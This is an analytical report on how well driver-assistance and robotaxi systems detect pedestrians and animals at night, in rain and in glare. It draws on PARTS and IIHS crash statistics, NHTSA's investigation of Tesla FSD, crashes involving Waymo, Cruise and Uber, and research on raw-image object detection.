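The newer American studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million cars from nine makers with police reports from 16 states. Pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9% (95% confidence interval 3 to 14%). Later that year, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) put the reduction at 8.5% for all injury crashes and 10% for those that killed or seriously injured someone.

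PARTS also used quasi-induced exposure. Its comparison crashes are those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Before any adjustment, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (P₁ / C₁) / (P₀ / C₀)

where P is the number of crashes with people, C is the number of comparison crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. In the first study, the cars with pedestrian AEB had 4,168 crashes with people and 290,485 comparison crashes, or 14.3 per thousand. The cars without it had 12,883 and 660,072, or 19.5 per thousand. That is a reduction of 26%, close to the IIHS figure.

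Most of this reduction disappeared when PARTS allowed for the cars' age, the driver's age and other differences. Newer cars tend to crash less whether or not they have the system, and they are more likely to have it. PARTS estimated the effect of model year from older cars without the system and subtracted it from the results for newer cars.

PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems may not recognise, while IIHS counted only pedestrians. IIHS compared more closely matched cars, but PARTS had more than ten times as many crashes and covered a wider range of models. For the average car on American roads up to 2023, a benefit of around 10% is therefore more plausible than 27%.

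Quasi-induced exposure overstates the benefit of emergency braking if the system makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, because this increases the number of comparison crashes. PARTS cites a separate check against actual miles driven, which supported the method.

### Unlit roads and rain since 2022

Neither PARTS study from 2025 found that the benefit of pedestrian AEB changed with light or weather. The first also found that automatic main beam made no difference on unlit roads, although the IIHS track results suggest it should. PARTS warns that it may have had too few crashes to detect such differences.

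PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers 7,447 injury crashes with complete records and reports how many of the cars had pedestrian AEB. As a rough check, the last column of the table shows the result of applying the unadjusted formula to those figures.

| Condition | Crashes with people | Share of those cars with the system | Share of comparison cars with it | Unadjusted reduction |
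|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4,161 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 25% |
| Dark, street lights | 2,056 | 23.9% | 32.0% | 33% |
| Dark, no street lights | 804 | 22.4% | 28.9% | 29% |
| Clear weather | 5,951 | 25.5% | 32.6% | 29% |
| Rain | 609 | 25.5% | 31.0% | 24% |

All these reductions are too large, for the same reason that the 26% was, but the differences between rows are still informative. They don't show the gap that IIHS found on unlit roads. But the figure for unlit roads is based on only 804 crashes, so it could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. If the overall bias is the same in the dark, a system with no effect would show an unadjusted reduction of about 22%, which is well within that range. So the data are consistent with no benefit on unlit roads, and also with a larger benefit than average.

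PARTS found no statistically significant effect of light or weather. It estimates that it would have needed about 10,900 crashes to confirm the differences it saw between lighting conditions, and about 35,600 for weather.

The crash records also end in September 2023. They include few of the cars that carmakers improved after IIHS began its night ratings in 2022 and none of the 2024 and 2025 models that AAA tested on its track. Some of those cars stopped reliably for a dummy in the dark, so the gap may have narrowed since, but none of these crash studies shows that it has closed.

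### What companies must report

PARTS covers emergency braking in cars that people drive themselves. For cars that steer and control their own speed, the main federal source of crash data is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting thresholds, which are stricter for automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 driver assistance.

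| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Damage over $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if no other vehicle was involved, or if the company's car hit another vehicle or object |

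Only people count as "vulnerable road users" under the order. If a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) kills a dog, Tesla has to report it only if someone also dies or goes to hospital, or an air bag goes off. A robotaxi company has to report the same collision if it causes any damage.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without that account, readers may not be able to tell whether the car braked.

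A company can only report crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send detailed data to their maker almost immediately, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A maker with better data links can therefore appear to have more crashes. Collisions with small animals are especially easy to miss. Hitting a 4 kg cat at 40 km/h changes the speed of a two-tonne car by less than 0.1 km/h, so the company may depend on camera footage, a passenger or a bystander to learn of the collision.

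The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel, let alone how far they travel at night or in rain. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

### Animal collisions

By December 2025, NHTSA had recorded at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo cars since 2021. Platform Aeronaut, a tracking website, has copies of four later federal reports, which bring the total to at least 18. *Report 30270-13663* (2026) concerns a raccoon hit at 3 a.m. in January, *Report 30270-15249* (2026) a deer hit at 1 a.m. in May, and *Report 30270-15002* (2026) a domestic animal hit in the early afternoon, also in May. Waymo filed the fourth report in July, about an unspecified animal hit shortly after 11 p.m.

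Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. With 18 reported collisions, that is one for every 15 million miles. This rate is unreliable because 18 is a minimum, and because the federal reports can also include cars with a safety driver on board, whose miles are not in Waymo's total. Even if the count were complete, chance variation means that 18 collisions would be compatible with a long-run average of 11 to 28 over the same distance.

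There is no good human figure to compare with Waymo's rate of animal collisions, because human crash rates usually come from police records and a driver who runs over a cat seldom calls the police. A low rate for Waymo could mean that its cars avoid animals well, that they drive where there are few animals, or that many collisions go unrecorded.

Three of the four 2026 collisions happened at night. If Waymo drives a quarter of its miles in darkness, the night rate in this tiny sample is nine times the day rate. If it drives half, the night rate is three times the day rate. Many wild animals are more active at night, so a higher rate would not prove that the sensors work less well in the dark. In at least two of the four cases, Waymo says the car slowed before it hit the animal, so the sensors had probably detected it.

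Crash counts for Tesla and Waymo would not be comparable even if they included miles driven. Most Teslas on the road use supervised driver assistance, and an animal's death alone does not make a crash reportable for those systems.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which sorts crashes into 11 types and gives results for each city. Of the collisions Waymo had reported, 43% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says it cannot estimate a reliable human rate for such minor collisions because human drivers rarely report them.

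IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using federal reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records. They also allowed for the cars' expensive sensors, since a light scrape can cost enough to pass the damage threshold, and then counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin (Safe Home Alabama, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

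This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in those cities. It is little help in judging how much the lidar and radar contribute, because the cars are also never drunk, tired or distracted. A city-wide average also can't show how the cars perform in the dark or in rain, because a fleet that did very well by day and only matched humans at night could still have an excellent average.

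According to Waymo (2025), the September 2025 release of its downloadable data lists each crash with its federal identifier. Researchers can use the identifier to look up the time and weather in NHTSA's files, and so count Waymo's crashes at night or in rain. But the mileage file gives miles by location, and calculating a crash rate for rainy nights would require the miles driven on rainy nights. Comparing that rate with human drivers would also require a human crash rate for the same streets and conditions.

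### Camera-only cars compared with other cars

These statistics cannot yet show whether camera-only cars hit more people at night or in rain than cars with additional sensors. PARTS doesn't separate emergency braking that uses only a camera from braking that also uses radar, and Tesla does not supply data to it. The IIHS crash study reports results by light and speed, but not by sensor type.

Tesla and Waymo both run robotaxis in Austin and report crashes to NHTSA, but their crash rates are hard to compare. Tesla's fleet is small, as Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* notes, so a few more or fewer crashes would change its rate considerably. The companies' software, routes and hours of service may also differ. Comparing Waymo with privately owned Teslas would be even less reliable, because a human supervises the Tesla and can prevent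 a crash after the cameras miss someone.

A comparison within PARTS would avoid some of these problems. Its data already include camera-only cars from at least three makers: Subaru, Honda (the Civic from 2022) and General Motors (the Chevrolet Trailblazer, which IIHS lists as camera-only). That may be enough to satisfy PARTS's rule against publishing results that could identify a single maker. The carmakers would have to add the sensor type to each car's record.

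Even then, there may be too few crashes. About 180 of the cars in PARTS's 804 crashes on unlit roads had pedestrian AEB. If a fifth of those were camera-only, their crash rate would have to be about 44% higher than that of the others to be distinguishable from chance. To have an even chance of detecting a 20% difference, PARTS would need about 720 crashes on unlit roads by cars with pedestrian AEB, four times as many. If rain is as common on unlit roads as elsewhere, only about 15 of the 180 cars crashed in rain.

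Even with data from more crashes, other differences between the cars would complicate the comparison, as they did on the track, and so would differences between their owners. Some owners drive more on dark rural roads, and some switch the system off, which PARTS's records don't show. Researchers could reduce these problems by studying a model that gained or lost its radar while little else changed, much as Cicchino compared cars with and without an optional extra.

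## Investigated crashes involving poor visibility, animals and a hidden child

Crash totals seldom show why a car failed to stop, but investigators of a single crash can ask for the car's video and logs, question witnesses and measure the road. The main American investigation of a camera-only system in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). One of the crashes that prompted it killed a woman on an Arizona motorway.

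### A death in low sun

On 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the people who had got out, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. Arizona police put the time at just after 5 p.m., according to KQED. NHTSA dates the crash 28 November, probably because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.

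At that hour, the sun was only about 2 degrees above the horizon. Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight hides the road ahead, though there were other signs of trouble, including a slowing car in the right lane, vehicles on the shoulder, and a bystander waving at traffic. The Tesla veered left and then back before it hit the 4Runner and Story. The driver wrote in his statement to police that by the time he saw the stopped cars, he "had no place to go to avoid them". The police did not charge him, because the sun had been in his eyes, and they said glare had also contributed to the first collision, according to the Associated Press story quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*.

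The police report does not mention FSD. The evidence that it was on comes from Tesla, which reported the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Because that order covers the 30 seconds before impact, Tesla's report alone does not show whether FSD or the driver was steering when the car veered.

The 4Runner was large enough to detect. At 76 metres, the stopping distance from 100 km/h on a dry road, a vehicle 1.8 metres tall would be almost 50 pixels high in the example camera from the optics calculations. But low sun removes contrast, much as oncoming headlamps do at night.

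### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024. It had four reports, including one of the Arizona crash, of Teslas that crashed with FSD on after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, partly because it includes newer model years.

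By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In 2024 it had described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but in 2026 it narrowed this to a failure to recognise that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. The newer wording suits a supervised system, where the driver is the backup.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A late alert is of little use at motorway speed. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who brakes one second after the alert can stop for a stationary vehicle only if the alert comes at least 2.7 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has been looking elsewhere will need more time.

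Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. Software that had already detected the vehicle could have kept estimating its position and slowed down when the view worsened. If it had never detected the vehicle, only a general response to the poor view, such as slowing down or alerting the driver, could have helped. NHTSA's summary does not give the number of crashes of each kind.

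Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal Arizona crash and one day after reporting the death to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it then. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* treats this as an admission that the remedy would not have helped in most of the cases, which is a fair reading of the other six. Even in the three, the update might have produced an earlier warning without preventing the crash. NHTSA wrote in March that its concern covers the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

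The true number of such crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several were for evidence that outside researchers lack.

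| Requested information | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024 | How often do cars using FSD crash per mile? |
| Tests in reduced visibility before and after Tesla dropped radar | Did detection get worse without radar? |
| Greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range does each condition take away? |
| Correct, missed and false detections of poor visibility | How often does the self-check fail? |
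| Video, logs and alerts from each crash | What did the car detect, and when did it warn? |

The agency also asked about "Radar Saves Us", a document that Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. What Tesla tested or found is not clear from the title, which could refer to a few crashes that radar prevented or to a broad comparison of cars with and without it.

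NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requested any study of how the change affected drivers. The change could have made the alert easier to miss, because a driver looking out of the side window can hear a chime but will not see a yellow message. Tesla may have had a reason for it, such as too many needless warnings. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses.

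The agency also wants to know whether Tesla's publicity matches the system's abilities. One of its 15 examples is a company post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe such claims may watch the road less closely in the conditions where their supervision matters most.

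### How far the findings apply to rain and darkness

The investigation provides only indirect evidence about darkness and heavy rain. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car "cannot clear". A footnote gives general rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlamps may clear. Rain too heavy for the wipers might fall within the definition, but the agency did not ask for detection distances in rain or at night.

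Over a distance of 50 metres, fog that reduces visibility to 100 metres removes about 78% of an object's contrast, while rain of 50 mm/h removes less than 20%. A crash in fog is therefore weak evidence of how the same car would perform in heavy rain with a clean windscreen. It is better evidence of how the car would perform in dense spray behind a lorry, or with a film of water that a worn wiper leaves on the glass.

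NHTSA's footnote is a reasonable way to limit the investigation, but headlamps only partly make up for darkness, as the IIHS trials with dipped headlamps showed.

The findings about warnings may carry over better than the findings about detection. If the self-check did not detect strong glare, it might also fail to detect that rain had blurred the image. Darkness is even harder for a self-check because a dark image can be normal. The software would have to distinguish an empty patch of road from one too dark to show a pedestrian.

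### Tesla's response

Tesla maintains that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that the driver must always be ready to intervene. On an earnings call in April 2026, its head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company had changed the cameras some months before. The change was to cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said it had "implemented stricter measures for the visibility of the camera", according to Electrek. In recent software, FSD is unavailable if residue or something similar obscures a camera's view.

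Those measures address part of the problem. Cleaner glass should reduce glare, because a dirty film scatters sunlight across the image. But even when the camera is clean, fog and dust can hide a stopped car, and the sun can still cause glare. Tesla relies on a separate "photon-counting" technique, which it says eliminates glare. NHTSA has asked when Tesla introduced the technique and which cars have it.

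Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled on undisclosed terms, so no jury will weigh the evidence about what the cameras recorded.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the tests before and after Tesla removed radar. As of late 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

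### A child behind a queue of cars

A Waymo car, which has lidar and radar as well as cameras, hit a child in good light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its first findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger at a primary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and headed north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing towards the stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

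The Suburban, which is about 1.9 metres tall, stood between her and the approaching Waymo. A 9-year-old is typically around 1.35 metres tall, so the Suburban's tall rear end would have hidden her completely until she reached the edge of the queue.

The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked and hit the child near its front-right headlamp. She was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path. The car stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and the sky was clear.

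The NTSB gives no impact speed, but Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. If the car hit her at 6 mph, after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, she would have come into view about 6 metres ahead of it, one second before impact. If the car was passing a metre from the queue, she covered about 2.7 metres in that second, which is a running pace for a child and fits the NTSB's description of a "rapid pace".

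### Whether a human would have done better

Waymo used its model of an attentive human driver to estimate that such a driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Critics replied that a careful human would have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash and is examining whether the car was cautious enough for that place and time.

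The two sides compare different things. Waymo's figure is for a human driver who starts at the same speed as its car, so it compares only how quickly each responds. The table also shows the effect of speed, using the reconstruction above, in which the girl appears 5.9 metres ahead.

| Speed when she appears | Reaction time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.3 s | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.6 s | 14 mph |
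| 17 mph | 0.75 s | almost 17 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.3 s | stops in time |
| 15 mph | 0.75 s | 13 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.75 s | 4 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.75 s | stops in time |

On these assumptions, the human driver in Waymo's comparison responds in about 0.6 seconds, which is quick for a person. The company is therefore probably right that most people driving at 17 mph would have hit her harder. But a driver with ordinary reactions would have hit her slightly less hard than the Waymo did if travelling at 12 mph, and would have stopped in time from 10 mph. The Waymo would have stopped in time from 15 mph if she had appeared at the same distance.

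A driver could do 17 mph there without being reckless. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and many parents would have been driving faster than the Waymo. However, a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier, and the queue outside a school was a clear reason to expect children. The strongest criticism is that a company that can program its whole fleet to pass a school at 10 or 12 mph should hold itself to the standard of a careful driver, not an average one with good reflexes. Passing five vehicles at the lower speed would have delayed the Waymo by a few seconds.

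A camera-only car would have had much the same view of the girl. If it had reacted as quickly, it would have hit her at about the same speed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these facts in March 2026.

### Dogs in San Francisco

On the morning of 21 May 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog on Toland Street in San Francisco. The car was driving itself, with a test driver in the driver's seat. Waymo said its system correctly identified the dog, which had run out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid hitting it.

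That is plausible, since no speed was safe in the parked-van example for an animal running at 5 metres per second. It was daylight and the software classified the dog correctly, but neither could help much. However, Waymo did not publish the car's speed or when it detected the dog, so outsiders cannot check whether driving a little slower would have saved the dog.

In a second case, after dark on 30 November 2025, a Waymo carrying passengers hit a small unleashed dog in the city's Western Addition district. The company confirmed the collision but did not say whether the car had detected the dog beforehand. That detail matters most for a crash at night because it would show whether the sensors missed the dog or the dog ran out too late for any car to stop.

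### A cat under a robotaxi

KitKat was a cat who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Late in the evening of 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped nearby to pick up passengers and ran over him as it pulled away. Waymo said that he had darted under the car as it was leaving. Surveillance video that The New York Times published in December showed that KitKat had been in front of the stopped car before he went underneath, and that a woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax him out, when it drove off.

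Darkness and the cat's small size probably do not explain this collision. A cat 2 metres from the example camera would be more than 250 pixels high, and Waymo's cars have sensors low on the body as well as on the roof. The software may still have failed to detect him, detected him in front of the car but discarded its record of him once he was out of view, or kept the record and pulled away regardless. Waymo's statement does not make clear which happened. The respective remedies would be better detection close to the car, a memory of where animals went, and a rule that the car must not move until the animal has come out.

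On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi also injured a pedestrian after losing track of her underneath it. Another driver's car had thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company whose cars used cameras, radar and lidar. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Outside engineers who reviewed the crash found that the car had lost track of her and mistaken the collision for a side impact.

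A human driver might have noticed the woman crouching beside the Waymo and waited, even without seeing the cat. The bystander waving on Interstate 17 and the school queue in Santa Monica were similar clues to hazards that were hard or impossible to see directly. Software could learn to use such clues from people's behaviour, which might especially help a camera-only car in glare, provided the people themselves are visible.

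### A deer and a camera-only car

Much less public information is available about crashes involving camera-only cars. In October 2024, a Tesla owner posted dashcam video of his car hitting a deer standing in the road at night. He said that FSD was on, did not slow down before the impact and kept driving afterwards. He also complained that the system often stopped for no reason.

The video is good evidence that the car hit a deer in plain view. The rest of the account comes only from the owner, because no agency published the car's logs. Even if FSD was on, it could have failed to brake for several reasons. At 76 metres, a deer one metre tall would be only about 27 pixels high, and dipped headlamps would put little light on it. The software may also have detected the deer but mislabelled or ignored it. The dashcam recording shows what reached a camera but not how the software interpreted it,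 so it cannot establish why the car did not brake.

Driving on after the impact is a separate problem. Even if the cameras had missed the deer, the car's motion sensors should register a hard knock to the front. A supervised system can leave the decision to stop to the driver, but a driverless car needs to detect that it has hit something.

Owners also post videos of Teslas braking or swerving for animals. Videos of escapes and collisions show what can happen, but nobody can work out a success rate from them because people are more likely to share a dramatic drive than an uneventful one.

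### From one crash to a cause

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. The NTSB's 2019 final report found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

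In that crash, 5.6 seconds was enough time for the car to stop from about 43 mph, and better sensors would not have fixed the problem. Without the logs, the crash would have looked like a failure to see someone in the dark, and critics would have called for better sensors.

The same caution applies to the claim that radar or lidar would have saved Johna Story. Sunlight does not affect radar, and a stopped 4Runner reflects radar waves strongly, so radar could well have helped. Carscoops suggests that lidar might have alerted the driver. But according to KQED, NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, began in 2021 with 11 reports of cars that had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla had only just begun to remove radar, so most of its cars on the road at that time still had it. Many driver-assistance systems give little weight to radar echoes from stationary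 objects, because bridges and road signs produce them constantly. Radar could therefore have prevented the Arizona crash only if the software had acted on the echo.

Investigators could test this more directly by driving a car with both cameras and radar towards a stopped vehicle in the same low sun, and comparing whether it brakes with the radar on and with it off. Tesla may already have similar results if it tested its cars in reduced visibility before and after it dropped radar in 2021. NHTSA has asked for those results.

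The nine crashes also do not show how often FSD fails in glare or fog. Investigators chose them because something went wrong, and they have no matching list of drives on which FSD handled those conditions safely. NHTSA could use the monthly mileage it requested to calculate an overall crash rate for FSD. To calculate a rate for glare, it would need the miles driven in glare, which Tesla would have to estimate from weather, time of day and direction of travel, or from the camera images.

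For most crashes, the public is not told even the basic sequence of events. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report on three more deaths in the federal records and on how much redaction limits what readers can learn from those records. For every collision with a person or animal, companies could publish when the car first detected the person or animal, how the software labeled them, how fast the car was going and when it braked, without revealing how the software works.

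## Trials of better cameras, cleaner lenses and adapted software

A carmaker that doesn't want to add radar or lidar can still use cameras that collect more light, keep water and dirt off the glass, and adapt the software to bad conditions. These changes can help in darkness and rain, and sometimes with small animals, but they don't reveal a child behind a van.

### Bigger lenses and quieter pixels

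Doubling every dimension of the example camera's lens and sensor, while keeping the same field of view and f-number, lets the camera collect four times as much light. If the number of pixels stays the same, each is twice as wide, and the dark coat at 60 metres gives 20 electrons per pixel instead of 5. If the larger sensor instead has four times as many pixels of the old size, each pixel collects only as much light as before, but a cat at 60 metres is 18 pixels high instead of 9.

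A wider lens opening also works better in rain. A 2 mm drop on the windscreen covers 77% of an opening 2.3 mm wide, but only 19% of one twice as wide. However, the wider lens needs about eight times as much glass and has to fit within the area that the wiper sweeps.

Reducing read noise takes no extra space. If the dark signal stays at 5 electrons, cutting read noise from 5 electrons to 1 raises the difference between the coat and the hedge from 0.95 to 1.3 times the total noise at 30 metres, and from 0.3 to 0.5 times at 60 metres. A chip with no read noise or dark signal would reach only 1.4 times at 30 metres and 0.7 times at 60 metres, because the light itself has shot noise.

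New hardware helps cars already on the road only if the maker replaces their parts. In April 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas built from early 2019 to early 2023 have computers and cameras that cannot support unsupervised driving. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) predicts that the options he outlined for those owners will be costly for the company.

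### High dynamic range

High-dynamic-range cameras combine exposures of different lengths. In the optics example, where a pixel can hold up to 10,000 electrons, an exposure 200 times shorter than the one used for the coat is just short enough to capture the oncoming lamp.

When a camera combines only two exposures, objects of medium brightness look noisy. An object slightly too bright for the long exposure gives about 50 electrons in the short one, so its signal-to-noise ratio drops from about 100 to 6. Adding a third exposure of intermediate length keeps the ratio above about 25. But the exposures happen at different moments, so moving objects may not line up in the combined image. LED lamps also flicker, so a very short exposure can show a lit traffic light as off.

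*RAWild* (2026) tests a detection method on driving scenes with 24 bits per value, enough for about 17 million brightness levels. In a few chosen example images, the method misses fewer objects in dark areas than competing methods do and draws tighter boxes around small, faint ones, but these examples don't establish how often that happens.

### Near-infrared headlamps

Silicon pixels respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so infrared lamps could light the road as far ahead as main beam does without dazzling oncoming drivers. In the IIHS trials, which give a rough idea of the possible gain, the average car that braked could avoid the dummy at up to 67 km/h on main beam and 49 km/h on dipped headlamps.

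The gain could be smaller in practice. Silicon sensors convert less near-infrared light than visible light, and rain scatters both. Leaves and many black fabrics reflect near-infrared strongly, so a black coat in front of a hedge could have even less contrast than in visible light. If many cars had near-infrared lamps, the lamps could also dazzle other cars' cameras.

### What raw data can recover

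Raw data are the numbers a camera's chip records before an image signal processor turns them into a picture for people, often with only 256 brightness levels per colour. *Dark-ISP* (2025) argues that this processing loses fine gradations and adds noise, which makes it harder to detect objects in low light.

The contrast lost to rounding depends on how bright the scene gets. With a standard brightness curve and a scene that peaks at 10,000 electrons, one brightness level near the dark coat represents about 3 electrons. That is less than the coat's noise of 7 electrons, so rounding does little harm. If the same curve also has to cover a headlamp at two million electrons, one level represents about 36 electrons, and most of the 10-electron difference between the coat and the hedge disappears. Real processors often adjust dark areas separately, which reduces the loss.

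Raw data would preserve that difference, but the difference would still be only 0.95 times the noise. *RAWild* likewise describes the signal-to-noise ratio as the main bottleneck in extremely dark scenes. Raw data also can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove a drop of water from the lens.

In *ILLRAW*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on AODRaw, a set of 7,785 raw photographs taken in varied light and weather. Their method replaces the detector's first layer with one designed for raw data. The new layer estimates how bright each part of the image is and treats green pixels separately from red and blue ones, because green pixels record more in the dark but saturate sooner. The table gives average precision (AP), with each detector trained on the kind of image listed.

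| Detector and input | Normal light | Low light | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN, processed images | 0.210 | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.144 |
| Cascade R-CNN, plain raw data | 0.206 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.146 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ILLRAW | 0.267 | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.184 |
| Deformable DETR, processed images | 0.183 | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.131 |
| Deformable DETR, plain raw data | 0.239 | 0.185 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
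| Deformable DETR, ILLRAW | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.224 | 0.186 |

Plain raw data barely helped Cascade R-CNN but helped Deformable DETR considerably. For each detector, one of the two figures comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between them. *RAWDet-7* (2026) finds that detectors trained on raw data can match, and sometimes beat, those trained on processed images.

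ILLRAW's gains are larger, and it slowed Cascade R-CNN only from 40.8 to 38.1 images per second. Compared with processed images, it raised Cascade R-CNN's AP by 30% in low light and 27% in normal light. Deformable DETR gained less in low light (32%) than in normal light (39%). If raw data helped mainly by preserving faint detail that processing destroys, the gains should be largest in low light. They were not consistently larger there, so much of the improvement probably comes from a better-designed first layer.

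The gains were smaller on LOD, a set of real low-light photographs. AP averaged over bicycles, cars, motorcycles and buses was 0.68 with processed images, 0.70 with plain raw data and 0.72 with ILLRAW. For cars alone, AP rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. The dataset has no class for people.

The main drawback of using raw images is the shortage of training data. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) notes that labelled raw datasets contain thousands of images, while ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary photographs, has a million. The paper proposes darkening raw images in software and adding the noise that a weak signal would have. Tests that only darken a clean daylight photograph leave out this noise.

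### Tesla's "photon counting"

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how the company would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind the cameras, because Tesla uses "direct photon counting" and bypasses the image signal processor. He said a car can "drive pretty much straight at the sun" and see in what looks like "the blackest of night", and that in fog it probably sees slightly better than the average person (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

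His description matches feeding raw data to the network. Ordinary image sensors record a charge proportional to the light, though they don't count individual photons. Published research supports the idea that processing images for human eyes can discard useful information, so detection may well have improved.

It does not support the claim that glare is no longer a problem. If stray sunlight adds 5,000 electrons to every pixel in part of the image, a stopped car may still show up in the raw data, and software can subtract the haze. If the sunlight fills those pixels to their 10,000-electron limit, the car's outline is missing from the raw data too. A shorter exposure would prevent this but make shaded areas darker and noisier. The claim about darkness has even less support, because shot noise remains in the raw data. Fog removes contrast before the light reaches the lens, so using raw data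 can only avoid further loss.

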